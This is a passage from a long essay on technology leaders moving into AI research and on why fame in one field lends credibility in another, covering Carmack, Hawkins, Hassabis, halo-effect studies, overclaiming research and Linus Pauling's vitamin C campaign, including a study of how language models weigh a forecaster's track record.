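Carmack stopped working alone in 2023, when Richard Sutton joined him. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Carmack called his work "formative to my AI education" in the announcement, Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*. By 2025 Keen had six researchers. In Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for a talk that year, Carmack listed his missteps, including working at too low a level and avoiding larger experiments for too long. In 2023 he had presented the delay in scaling up as a strength. He had also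 decided against large language models because they "can know everything without learning anything". That choice looks worse in 2026, because these models have produced much of the field's recent progress.

Keen's main published result is a robot that plays old Atari video games. By 2020, DeepMind had already taught programs to play nearly all of these games at human level (Notes by Lex, *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*), but in simulations that paused while the program chose its next move. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose last author is Carmack, describes a machine that watches a real screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. The game keeps running while the machine chooses a move, and the joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a signal appears on the screen, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose.

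The system learned six games in repeated runs of five and a half hours each, a total of about 145 hours without human help. The researchers then moved what it had learned to a second robot of identical design, where it did worse on all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. It improved in the two games where the researchers let it keep learning on the new robot.

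Much of the paper concerns screws that came loose, plastic gears that wore out and motors that jerked the joystick until it broke. Someone who had built rockets and headsets could help with all of this, and it may be a good example of technical referred expertise, although the paper doesn't record who solved which problem. Specialists accepted the paper for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. The work produced useful research equipment and an interesting finding about robots, but it is a long way from the half-dozen missing insights Carmack set out to find.

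In July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed, the paper's first author, left to found their own company, Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack and Keen in his announcement (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that he and Javed still share Keen's belief in learning from experience but think current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" rather than adjustments. Their departure is a serious loss for so small a team but weak evidence about Carmack. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's best-known work, also left to start a company that year (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*), and few people would take his departure as evidence that DeepMind had failed.

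### Jeff Hawkins

Hawkins became famous for the PalmPilot, which his company Palm released in 1996. Earlier pen computers had sold badly, partly because they misread people's handwriting. Hawkins had users learn a simplified alphabet, which avoided a problem in machine perception that engineers could not yet solve cheaply.

Jeff Hawkins was interested in the brain before the PalmPilot existed. He began graduate study in biophysics at Berkeley in 1986, but the university turned down his proposal for a thesis on the workings of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that people use for perception, language and planning. He left without a doctorate. After he became rich, he returned to the field by founding the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and the company Numenta in 2005, as The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory* recounts.

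Numenta's researchers developed what Hawkins calls the Thousand Brains Theory. The neocortex contains many thousands of similar columns of cells. According to the theory, each column learns its own models of whole objects by tracking where on an object its input comes from. A person touching a cup with one fingertip in the dark may need several touches to recognise it, but can recognise it at once by grasping it with five fingers. The theory explains this by proposing that the columns for each finger share information about possible objects and settle on the one that fits the input from every finger.

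Hawkins concludes that AI needs a new foundation. The Thousand Brains Project's *About the project* says the brain works on "principles fundamentally different from current AI systems", and he has argued in interviews that deep learning is only elaborate pattern matching. He is more cautious when he writes for specialists. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) calls its approach "alternative, complementary", which allows that deep learning may also be useful.

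The theory has produced far less in AI than in print. Numenta's early software could spot unusual patterns in streams of data but never rivalled deep learning at recognising images or speech. In 2023 the company began selling software that made ordinary language models run faster on standard processors. The Thousand Brains Project, now a separate non-profit, is developing a system called Monty, which learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them. The Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reports that the team made 197 sets of changes to the code in the first three months of 2026 and got a prototype working in a physics simulator. This is steady work, but it doesn't show that the method can compete with the systems it is meant to improve on. One question at the project's public presentation in December 2025 was whether Monty would work at a large scale, which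 nobody has yet demonstrated (Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025)).

Hawkins has published in neuroscience journals, and researchers there discuss his theory, though experiments have not confirmed its central claim. AI specialists have been less receptive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a 2014 online question session that Hawkins had the right intuition but greatly underestimated the difficulty of turning the ideas into working systems. Twelve years later, that looks like a fair judgment. Readers outside both fields have been more receptive, including Bill Gates, who recommended Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* in 2021.

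### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis had achieved less than Carmack or Hawkins when he changed fields. He was a very strong chess player as a child, helped design the successful game Theme Park as a teenager and earned a computer science degree at Cambridge. In 1998 he founded a games company, Elixir Studios. Its first game was supposed to simulate a country of a million people with their own beliefs, but the version Elixir released in 2003 was far more modest, and the company closed in 2005.

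Hassabis then took a doctorate at University College London, where he worked with Eleanor Maguire. For a 2007 paper, they and two colleagues asked people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach. Most could produce only disconnected fragments, which suggested that people use some of the same brain processes to remember and to imagine. The journal Science counted this among the year's ten most important breakthroughs. By specialists' own standards, Hassabis therefore had contributory expertise in neuroscience before he asked anyone to fund his ideas about AI.

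Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, who had a doctorate in the theory of machine intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman. They proposed to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This goal was at least as ambitious as any Carmack or Hawkins has stated, and an outsider in 2010 would have had little reason to believe they could achieve it. But DeepMind soon produced results that other people could check. In 2013 it presented a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen, and in 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

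AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, passed a harder test. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, competitors use proteins' chains to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind did not have the measured shapes, so it could not have tuned AlphaFold to match them. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

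Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half went to Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold. According to the Nobel committee, more than two million people had used AlphaFold by then. Specialists have never endorsed Carmack's or Hawkins's AI work on a similar scale. AlphaFold's value for medicine is less certain. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to use such systems to design drugs, has not yet brought one to market.

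Hassabis had no training in protein science, however. Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry and had simulated proteins professionally. Hassabis chose a problem that AI might solve, which his doctorate may have taught him to recognise, and gave capable people the means to work on it. That role resembles Gary Sanders's at LIGO more than Hassabis's own earlier work as a neuroscientist.

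### Retraining and specialist company

| | Carmack | Hawkins | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Taught himself from papers and by programming | Began a doctorate, then studied at his own institute | Completed a doctorate in neuroscience |
| Writing for specialists | A conference paper in 2026 | Papers in neuroscience journals from the 2000s on | Papers before and after founding DeepMind |
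| Working with specialists | Mostly alone until 2023, then a team of six | Neuroscientists and programmers he employed | AI researchers from the start, later hundreds |
| Main result in AI | A robot for studying how machines learn | An early research system, Monty | AlphaGo and AlphaFold |

The pattern suggests that people do better in a new field if they retrain, publish for its specialists and work with people already in it. This may be because a doctoral student has supervisors and reviewers who find mistakes before the public does, while a rich founder can hire people who share his assumptions. Going back to university also led Hassabis to his co-founder, Legg, whom he met while both were researchers in London.

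The three conditions don't explain the results equally well. Hawkins published for specialists for years without much success in AI. At Keen, Carmack worked with Sutton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, who had also co-founded DeepMind's Alberta laboratory in 2017, according to the University of Alberta's *AI's architect*. Access to a first-rate specialist therefore can't explain the difference between Keen's results and DeepMind's, though the number of specialists might.

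The clearest difference is that Hassabis completed a doctorate, but it was in neuroscience, and it's hard to say how much of it DeepMind used. DeepMind's Atari program stored past moves and learned from them again later, which its creators compared to the hippocampus replaying memories. A computer scientist had already proposed that method in the early 1990s, so a team without neuroscientists could have found it in the literature.

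The three men also differed in money, timing and choice of method. Hassabis started two years before deep learning began to transform the field, and from 2014 he had Google's computers and money. Carmack started Keen when several laboratories were already far ahead, and he deliberately explored ideas they had neglected. Hawkins set aside the methods that later succeeded. Any of these differences could explain the results, even if retraining had no effect.

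### The missing failures

Carmack and Hawkins were famous before they turned to AI, so people would have written about their efforts whether or not they succeeded. Hassabis is well known largely because of DeepMind's success. If the company had closed in 2012, hardly anyone outside the games industry would remember that he had taken a doctorate and tried to build intelligent machines.

This can make retraining look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose 100 little-known people retrain and move into AI, 10 celebrities move without retraining, and everyone has a 10% chance of success. Ten of the little-known people succeed and become famous, while the other 90 go back to ordinary jobs and get no coverage. One celebrity succeeds and nine fail, but journalists cover all ten. In the published stories, everyone who retrained succeeded, compared with one in ten of those who did not.

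The example is extreme, but its main assumption is realistic, because a person with money and a famous name can enter a field without going back to university. Adding more celebrated cases would not help, because they would also be selected for fame. A single counterexample would not settle much either. Greg Brockman, one of the OpenAI founders who tried to recruit Carmack, was a software engineer without a degree. He wrote in 2019 that he had become a machine learning practitioner in about nine months with help from expert colleagues, but he too is known mainly because his company succeeded.

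Research on transfer has found that little specialist skill carries over to a new field without training in that field, which is a separate reason to expect such training to matter. To measure how much it matters, researchers would need a list of people drawn up before anyone knew how they would fare, such as the applicants to a training programme. From 2016, for example, the Google Brain Residency gave people from various backgrounds a year of work alongside the company's AI researchers. It had far more applicants than places, so researchers could compare the later careers of those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups would have started with similar ability and ambition, and the comparison would include people in both whose failures went unnoticed.

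## How success in one field raises credibility in another

Investors gave John Carmack $20 million for AI research before he had any results in the field, and Jeff Hawkins's theory of the brain has persuaded general readers more easily than AI specialists. Both men were already famous for other work. The halo effect, the tendency to rate a person's unobserved qualities more highly because of one known good quality, may partly explain their reception. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, though mostly with soldiers, lecturers and scientists rather than company founders.

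### Cadets who were good at everything

Edward Thorndike, one of the two psychologists behind the common-elements theory of transfer, described the halo effect in 1920 after studying how American officers rated soldiers on intelligence, physique, leadership and character. Officers who gave a man a high score for one quality tended to give him high scores for the others, instead of judging each quality separately.

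*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on selecting staff, gives some of Thorndike's figures as correlations, which are 0 if two qualities are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, the average correlation between their ratings for general ability as an officer and ability as a pilot was 0.67.

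The figure for pilots is the most relevant to technology leaders, because flying is a specialised skill that an officer may or may not have. But a high correlation doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. Good officers may be quicker to learn flying, and without a separate test of each ability nobody can say how much of the 0.67 was error. Seven decades later, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) argued that researchers still could not separate true halo, where good qualities really do go together, from the illusory kind. It proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as an outcome in their studies.

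### One lecturer, two manners

An experiment can avoid the problem by keeping the person the same and changing only one quality. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed a French-speaking Belgian lecturer in two seven-minute interviews about his teaching. In one he was warm, enjoyed class discussion and respected his students. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Half of the 118 University of Michigan students in the study watched each version. They then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his looks, mannerisms and accent.

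On an eight-point scale, the students gave the warm lecturer an average likeability rating of 5.48 and the cold one 3.18. Most who saw the warm version found his looks appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same looks irritating. About half the first group liked his accent, but an overwhelming majority of the second found it irritating. The published test statistics imply gaps between the groups of roughly 0.9 standard deviations for looks, 0.75 for mannerisms and 0.7 for accent, which are large for a psychology experiment.

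The lecturer may have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students. The students' ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the films. But the group was too small to rule out a modest real difference, and without sound the students couldn't judge whether his accent was harsher when he was being cold.

The students didn't know that their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Most of those asked said it hadn't, and students who had seen the cold version reported the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A founder's success with rockets may likewise influence how listeners judge his views on AI, even if they sincerely believe it doesn't.

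Nisbett and Wilson distinguish between a weak halo effect, in which people use a general impression to guess at qualities they know little about, and a strong one, in which the impression changes how they judge qualities they can observe. Most people who hear a founder talk about AI have little else to judge by, so the weak effect is enough to explain their trust. Such guesses are reasonable if the known and unknown qualities tend to go together.

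The strong halo effect is harder to defend because it changes how people judge work they can assess for themselves. In a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, male students gave an essay a much higher mark if they thought an attractive woman had written it. The difference was greatest when the essay was poor. If fame works the same way, it will add more credibility to a weak argument about AI than to a strong one.

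### Good results and good leaders

In February 2005, *Fortune* ranked the computer maker Dell first among the world's most admired companies. Two years later, its results had weakened, its founder had removed the chief executive, and commentators were blaming complacency. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, points out that Dell's managers had known since the late 1990s that their lead would not last, and had moved into printers, storage and televisions. He thinks that if they had tried software or consulting and failed, the press would have accused them of arrogance instead.

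Profits are easier to measure than leadership or company culture, so observers use profits to judge both. Rosenzweig cites an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, who told some groups that they had done well at a task and others that they had done badly, although all had done about equally well. Members who believed their group had succeeded remembered it as more united, better at communicating and more open to change. James Meindl and colleagues similarly found that people described leaders very differently depending on how the company was doing.

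Knowing that a leader succeeded can bias how people describe that leader, which makes it hard to learn the causes of success from interviews and biographies. The 1994 bestseller *Built to Last*, by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, compared 18 outstanding companies with 18 merely good ones. Their researchers read more than 100 books and 3,000 documents, many of them by people who already knew which companies had done best. Rosenzweig explains that reading more sources reduces random errors but not a bias the sources share, such as a tendency to describe successful companies as visionary.

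He also reports that over the next five years, profitability rose at five of the outstanding companies, fell at eleven and stayed the same at one. An earlier bestseller, *In Search of Excellence*, praised 35 companies for which figures were available. Five of these later became more profitable and 30 became less profitable. These declines are weaker evidence of a halo effect than Staw's experiment, because any group chosen for being at the top will tend to fall back, as Rosenzweig partly concedes.

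Hindsight weakens most of the testimony about Elon Musk's technical knowledge, because Ashlee Vance and Walter Isaacson interviewed his colleagues after SpaceX and Tesla had succeeded. Musk overruled his staff to give the Model S an aluminium body, and he insisted on a heavily automated factory for the Model 3. Both decisions seem about equally stubborn, but people now regard the aluminium body as visionary and the automated factory as a blunder.

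Decisions that people made before they knew the outcome are better evidence. Tom Mueller and NASA both backed SpaceX before it had reached orbit, so its later success can't have influenced them. The halo effect is also unlikely to have distorted the evidence of the $3,900 actuator, because its price didn't depend on what anyone thought of Musk.

### Scientists, gurus and influencers

People don't always believe a speaker they think well of. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues tested belief more directly in *The Einstein effect*. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries made-up statements that sounded profound but meant nothing. Each participant read one statement under the name and photograph of a scientist in front of a chalkboard, and another under the name and photograph of a spiritual guru against a background of stars.

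On a seven-point scale of credibility, the scientist's nonsense scored 0.70 points higher than the guru's. The scientist scored higher in every country, although the researchers had predicted no overall difference. The gap shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, so someone two standard deviations more religious than average would still have rated the scientist about 0.3 points higher.

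Hoogeveen and colleagues also report that 76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. These figures probably overstate how gullible people were, because the midpoint was the most common answer and many may have chosen it to say they couldn't tell. The experiment also had no anonymous version of the statements, so it can't show whether the scientist gained credibility or the guru lost it.

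The Einstein effect is an effect of status rather than spillover between fields, because a meaningless statement belongs to no field and so the scientist was not speaking outside his own. The paper opens with a case that comes closer to spillover, that of Scott Atlas, a radiologist who advised the White House during the COVID-19 pandemic. He told the public to believe the science and said that he was telling them the science, but specialists in infectious disease accused him of misrepresenting it. To find out whether his standing in radiology made people believe him about infection, an experimenter would have to compare him with an equally eminent infectious disease specialist and with someone of no standing.

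*Beyond the Facts* (Dioikitopoulos, Megalokonomou and colleagues, 2026) compared medical scientists with social media influencers who read out the same message in favour of vaccination. All the speakers were real people well known in Greece. Dioikitopoulos (2025) had registered a plan under the same title to recruit about 1,000 people from a university in Athens. A third would watch an ordinary video, a third would see the speakers in virtual reality and a third would watch something unrelated.

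Participants found the scientists much more credible than the influencers, but the scientists were no more persuasive on average. The message raised trust in vaccines for at least six months, whoever delivered it. The scientists were most persuasive to people who thought them reliable and knowledgeable, while the influencers relied on charm, familiarity and reputation.

The influencers persuaded people on a subject far outside their own field, but the experiment can't show whether their fame helped, because it had no unknown speaker for comparison. A stranger might have been just as persuasive with the same script. The result does show that people can know that a speaker is not an expert and still change their minds. Surveys that measure only whether people regard a founder as an expert on AI could therefore underestimate the founder's influence.

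Other recent experiments have found that a speaker's stated expertise has little effect on credibility. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise affects message credibility in science communication* describes three. In the first, 203 readers found a text more credible when its supposed author had high expertise. A repeat with 182 other readers found no effect. In the third, with 206 readers, academic expertise raised credibility but personal experience of the subject did not. The samples were small, and an effect that appears in some samples of this size but not in others is probably modest.

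Dolan (2025), in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*, reports a larger experiment by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova in which 1,054 American adults rated the accuracy of four claims, on immigration, taxes, genetically modified food and climate change. Participants rated claims as slightly more accurate when they were credited to any expert than when they had no source, mostly for taxes and climate. The expert's field made no consistent difference. However, Reyes Cordova grouped fields by their politics, comparing economists and agricultural scientists, whose work is associated with industry, with sociologists and environmental scientists, who often study the harm that industry does. His comparison doesn't show how people respond to an expert whose field is unrelated to the claim.

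### Where listeners stop extending credit

The most direct test of spillover compares academics writing about their own subject with academics writing about something else. According to Social Science Space (2026), readers initially trusted academics more than practitioners, such as people who run businesses. When an economist wrote about the economy or a management scholar wrote about companies, this trust extended to what readers would pay for the writing. When academics wrote outside their field, they lost most of this advantage.

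Readers also tended to find an author less credible when researchers introduced the author as both a scholar and a practitioner. Technology founders often present themselves similarly, as engineers who also know how business works, which may help them less than they expect. But readers in such experiments know almost nothing about the author except a job title, whereas millions of people have watched SpaceX's rockets land. The finding shows that an ordinary expert's credibility doesn't extend far beyond their own field, but it leaves open whether a celebrity's does.

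Even young children place limits on expertise. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) reviews earlier research, including Landrum and Mills's finding that children expect a specialist's knowledge to stop at the edge of the specialism. Koenig and Jaswal found that children credit a knowledgeable person with expertise only in a narrow area, but lose confidence in someone on other subjects once that person proves ignorant of one. Einav and Robinson found that children prefer a person who gets answers right alone to one who gets them right with help. Adults who credit a chief executive with everything the company's engineers have done overlook the distinction these children made, although the public, unlike the children, rarely sees who helped.

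### How language models extend a track record

Guan's own experiments test language models, which many people now consult about whom to believe. The experiments are set in an invented village where two men forecast each week whether the river will rise or fall. One has been right in 18 of the past 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each model rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim was to be true when one of the men endorsed it. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others gave a natural or spiritual cause for something in the village, such as blaming a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground.

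The table shows how many points a claim gained when the better forecaster endorsed it instead of the worse one.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

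Guan emphasises that little credibility carried over from natural to spiritual claims, partly because most models gave the spiritual claims almost no chance of being true, whoever endorsed them. When Guan told the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the gap remained large for the two Claude models and GPT-5, shrank for DeepSeek and disappeared for Qwen.

The column for natural causes is more relevant to engineers who comment on AI. Skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowing what causes a fever, yet five of the six models still gave the better forecaster much of the same credit. Qwen kept 44% of the advantage it gave that forecaster on the river, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek kept all of it. People might do the same, on the assumption that someone careful about rivers is careful about everything, but Guan didn't ask people these questions. The experiment also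 used only eight pairs of causes, and none of the six models was among the best available by the time the paper appeared.

Guan also repeated the experiment with scientists and gurus, and the models mostly reversed the human result. They tended to rate vague spiritual language as more credible when it came from the guru, but generally rated the scientist as more credible when Guan rewrote the text with words from physics. The models seem to have matched the speaker to the subject more closely than people did. A model might therefore give less weight to a rocket builder's opinion of neural networks than a human reader would, though it might also treat all engineering as one subject.

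### How politics takes credibility away

*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022. At least once in that period, 44% took a side on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional scientists whose profiles included posts based on real tweets. The table compares each kind of scientist with one who posted nothing partisan.

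| Scientist's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same pattern. Strongly Republican scientists probably lost the most credibility because Democrats distrusted them and Republicans preferred moderate Republicans to the most conservative ones. Democrats, however, trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones. In a reverse halo effect, participants also thought less of the research itself when they saw strong political posts, although the posts gave no information about its quality.

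Politics can also affect how people judge a speaker's qualifications. Ko Cruz, writing for the University of California, Irvine, describes research by Güngör and colleagues with more than 2,400 participants. People exaggerated the qualifications of public intellectuals whose politics they shared, rating their education as more relevant and their experience as more extensive than their biographies justified. Participants apparently valued expertise, since they credited it to the people they agreed with. Someone who already likes a founder's politics may therefore sincerely believe that a career in rockets is preparation for judging AI.

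Musk's political activity makes it hard to tell how much his engineering record still improves his public standing. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 42% of American adults viewed him favourably and 54% unfavourably. Most Republicans liked him and most Democrats did not. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less popular, at 25% favourable and 67% unfavourable.

Trust in AI companies is also low. Pew reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts it surveyed. These results are evidence against the idea that the public simply admires technology leaders, but they measure confidence in how companies will act, not belief in what their leaders say about the technology. A person could dislike Musk, distrust his company and still assume he is right about when superhuman AI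 will arrive.

### The "omnigenius"

Gautam Mukunda, who writes about leadership, uses "omnigenius" to mean the imaginary ability to excel at everything after excelling at one thing. His main example is Musk's work at DOGE. DOGE dismissed hundreds of people from the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, and the government reversed many of the dismissals within 48 hours, once it understood what those workers did. DOGE also had to delete the five largest savings listed on its website after journalists showed they were wrong.

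Mukunda blames the halo effect for giving such people power in fields they don't know. It may well have helped Musk, but he had also spent more than $250 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. A president may give a large donor a job without believing the donor is a genius at everything. Trump gave Musk his authority, and the halo effect better explains why so many other people expected Musk to do the job well.

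Mukunda's business examples are open to a similar doubt, because hindsight can distort stories about leaders who failed after changing industry as much as stories about leaders who succeeded. He says that John Sculley sold soft drinks brilliantly at PepsiCo but nearly derailed Apple. Many people remember Sculley that way, and Apple's profits were collapsing when he left in 1993. But its annual sales had grown about tenfold in his ten years there, from roughly $800 million to $8 billion.

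### How much credit is reasonable

A successful engineer deserves some credit outside engineering. Intelligence, persistence and skill at choosing staff are useful in many fields, and people who have unusually high levels of them are more likely to succeed in the first place. How much credit is reasonable depends on how closely ability in engineering correlates with ability in the other field.

Suppose an engineer is three standard deviations above average at designing rockets, which puts her in the top 0.2% of the population. If the true correlation between ability at rocket design and ability at machine learning were 0.3, the best guess would place her 0.9 standard deviations above average in machine learning, at about the 82nd percentile. If the correlation were 0.67, the figure in Thorndike's officer ratings, the best guess would be two standard deviations, or the 98th percentile. Nobody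 has measured the true correlation for these two fields, but the example shows how an observer who overestimates it can mistake a promising beginner for an authority. Even the 98th percentile of the population would be unremarkable among professional AI researchers, most of whom have their jobs because they are good at AI research.

A leader's resources are also some reason to believe their claims, particularly claims about their own company. If Musk says that SpaceX will build a data centre of a certain size, his money and his record of building things quickly are good reasons to believe him. They are much weaker reasons to believe that AI will do any digital task at a superhuman level by a given date, because that depends on discoveries that no single company controls. Musk may also have seen unreleased models that outsiders haven't. That is an advantage, but it comes from owning an AI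 laboratory, and the heads of other leading laboratories have it too.

Listeners go wrong most easily by counting one success several times. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a founder is exceptionally able, and that exceptionally able founders succeed three times as often as others. After one success, the odds should be 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The listener then reads an admiring biography and hears an investor praise the founder. If the biography and the praise are both based only on that success, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 75%. A listener who treated the biography and the praise as new evidence of the same strength would reach odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. Goldman makes the same argument about an expert who merely repeats another. Later successes should also count for less if the founder's reputation helped bring them about.

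Even a correct estimate of the founder's general ability is only weak evidence of whether the founder is right about AI. Suppose exceptionally able outsiders answered disputed yes-or-no questions about AI correctly 60% of the time, and other outsiders 50%. The listener who saw a 75% chance that the founder was exceptionally able should then give the founder a 57.5% chance of being right, and the listener who saw a 96% chance should give 59.6%. On these assumptions, praise for the founder's rockets could not raise the figure above 60%; that would take evidence of what the founder knows about AI.

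## Why experts overreach, and when they may judge outside their field

Like their listeners, people who succeed in one field may sincerely overestimate how far that success extends. Psychologists have tested how well people know the limits of their own knowledge, and philosophers have debated when an expert may pass judgment in someone else's field.

### Claiming to know what does not exist

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, studied overclaiming, which is saying that one knows things one does not, by asking people about made-up terms such as "annualized credit". They used made-up terms because nobody can really know what one means, whereas someone who claims to understand a real term such as inflation may be boasting or may understand it.

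In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of them invented. Those who thought they knew most about finance were most likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. The same was true in biology, literature, philosophy and geography, but people's confidence in one subject predicted overclaiming only in that subject. The association's *Impossible Knowledge* gives the example of people who see themselves as experts on computers but not on Renaissance art, and who overclaim only about computers.

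To check whether some of these people were bluffing, the researchers warned 49 participants that some terms on a list would be fictitious. A bluffer should become more careful after such a warning, but the self-rated experts still tended to claim familiarity with the invented terms "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual", so they apparently believed what they said.

A correlation could also arise because some people exaggerate both their general knowledge and their knowledge of particular terms. The researchers therefore tried to change how expert people felt by randomly assigning them an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places or no quiz. The easy quiz left people feeling more knowledgeable about geography, and they were then more likely than the others to claim to know places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. A few may have been thinking of the real Cashmere,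 in neighbouring Washington, but that can't explain why the easy quiz made the mistake more common.

In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 of their own studies and found that the more people actually knew about a topic, the less they overclaimed. Experts in medicine and developmental psychology also overclaimed less than novices. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who also considered themselves experts. The experts judged almost automatically whether they knew a term, while people who knew less thought it over and may have convinced themselves it was familiar. But OBHDP (2024), the management journal that published the research, described the protection as only "modest".

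The two papers suggest that the people most likely to overclaim are those who feel like experts but know little. A leader entering a new field could easily be one of them. But because overclaiming stays within a subject, feeling like an expert on rockets should lead someone to overclaim about AI only if it also raises their opinion of their own knowledge of AI, perhaps because they think of both as engineering.

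A little study may make people more likely to overreach. In *Learning More Than You Can Know* (2025), Atir and Dunning report that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge of invented finance terms than students who had taken a different class. A class in psychology and law had the same effect, which was still present two years later. In two further experiments, introductory training on GPS made people more confident about real material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers allowed for their test scores. The training made them feel more expert and taught them enough to imagine plausible meanings for unfamiliar phrases. A founder who has spent a week in briefings on neural networks knows words like "layer" and "weight", and could probably imagine a meaning for almost any phrase that combined them.

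Familiar words alone can also make people overestimate what they know. In seven studies summarised by OBHDP (2025), people were more likely to claim knowledge of invented finance terms when these appeared beside well-known terms, such as "bond" and "debt", than beside obscure ones, such as "hurdle rate". They seem to have recognised the easy words, concluded that they knew the subject and assumed that they knew the other terms too. A rocket engineer hears many familiar words in a discussion of AI, but some, such as "model" and "validation", mean something different there.

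These experiments measured what people said about words, not how well they made decisions, and a wrong answer had little consequence for the participants. A chief executive has more at stake and may have staff who correct mistakes. But staff can help only if they dare to speak up, as the case of Twitter's engineers shows.

### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

The chemist Linus Pauling is the usual example of a great scientist who went wrong outside his field. In the late 1920s he used quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond, and in 1954 he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He later won the Peace Prize for opposing nuclear weapons, and he is still the only person to have won two unshared Nobel Prizes. *Nobelists Gone Wild*, by Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, traces his enthusiasm for vitamins to 1941, when he developed a serious kidney disease. His doctor put him on a low-protein,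 salt-free diet and vitamin supplements. He brought the disease under control and credited the supplements, although the diet could equally well have been responsible.

In 1970 Pauling claimed that people who took 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C a day could catch 45% fewer colds. He reportedly took at least 12,000 milligrams a day, 200 times the recommended amount, and up to 40,000 when he felt a cold coming on. Later trials found that regular vitamin C makes adults' colds about 8% shorter but does not stop most people from catching them.

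Pauling also came to believe that vitamin C could treat cancer. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, reported that 100 patients with advanced cancer who received 10,000 milligrams a day had survived three to four times as long as 1,000 others from the same hospital. But the study was not randomized, and critics objected that the groups were not matched for how far the cancer had advanced or how well the patients could still function. If the treated patients were less ill at the start, they would have lived longer than the others even without the vitamin.

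The Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, then ran three trials in which neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving vitamin C. None found any benefit. Pauling objected that patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened their natural defences. The clinic chose patients who had not had chemotherapy for a trial published in 1985, but he rejected that result too. The philosopher Ballantyne (2019) recounts in *Epistemic Trespassing* how Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science while makers of vitamin tablets helped pay for his campaign.

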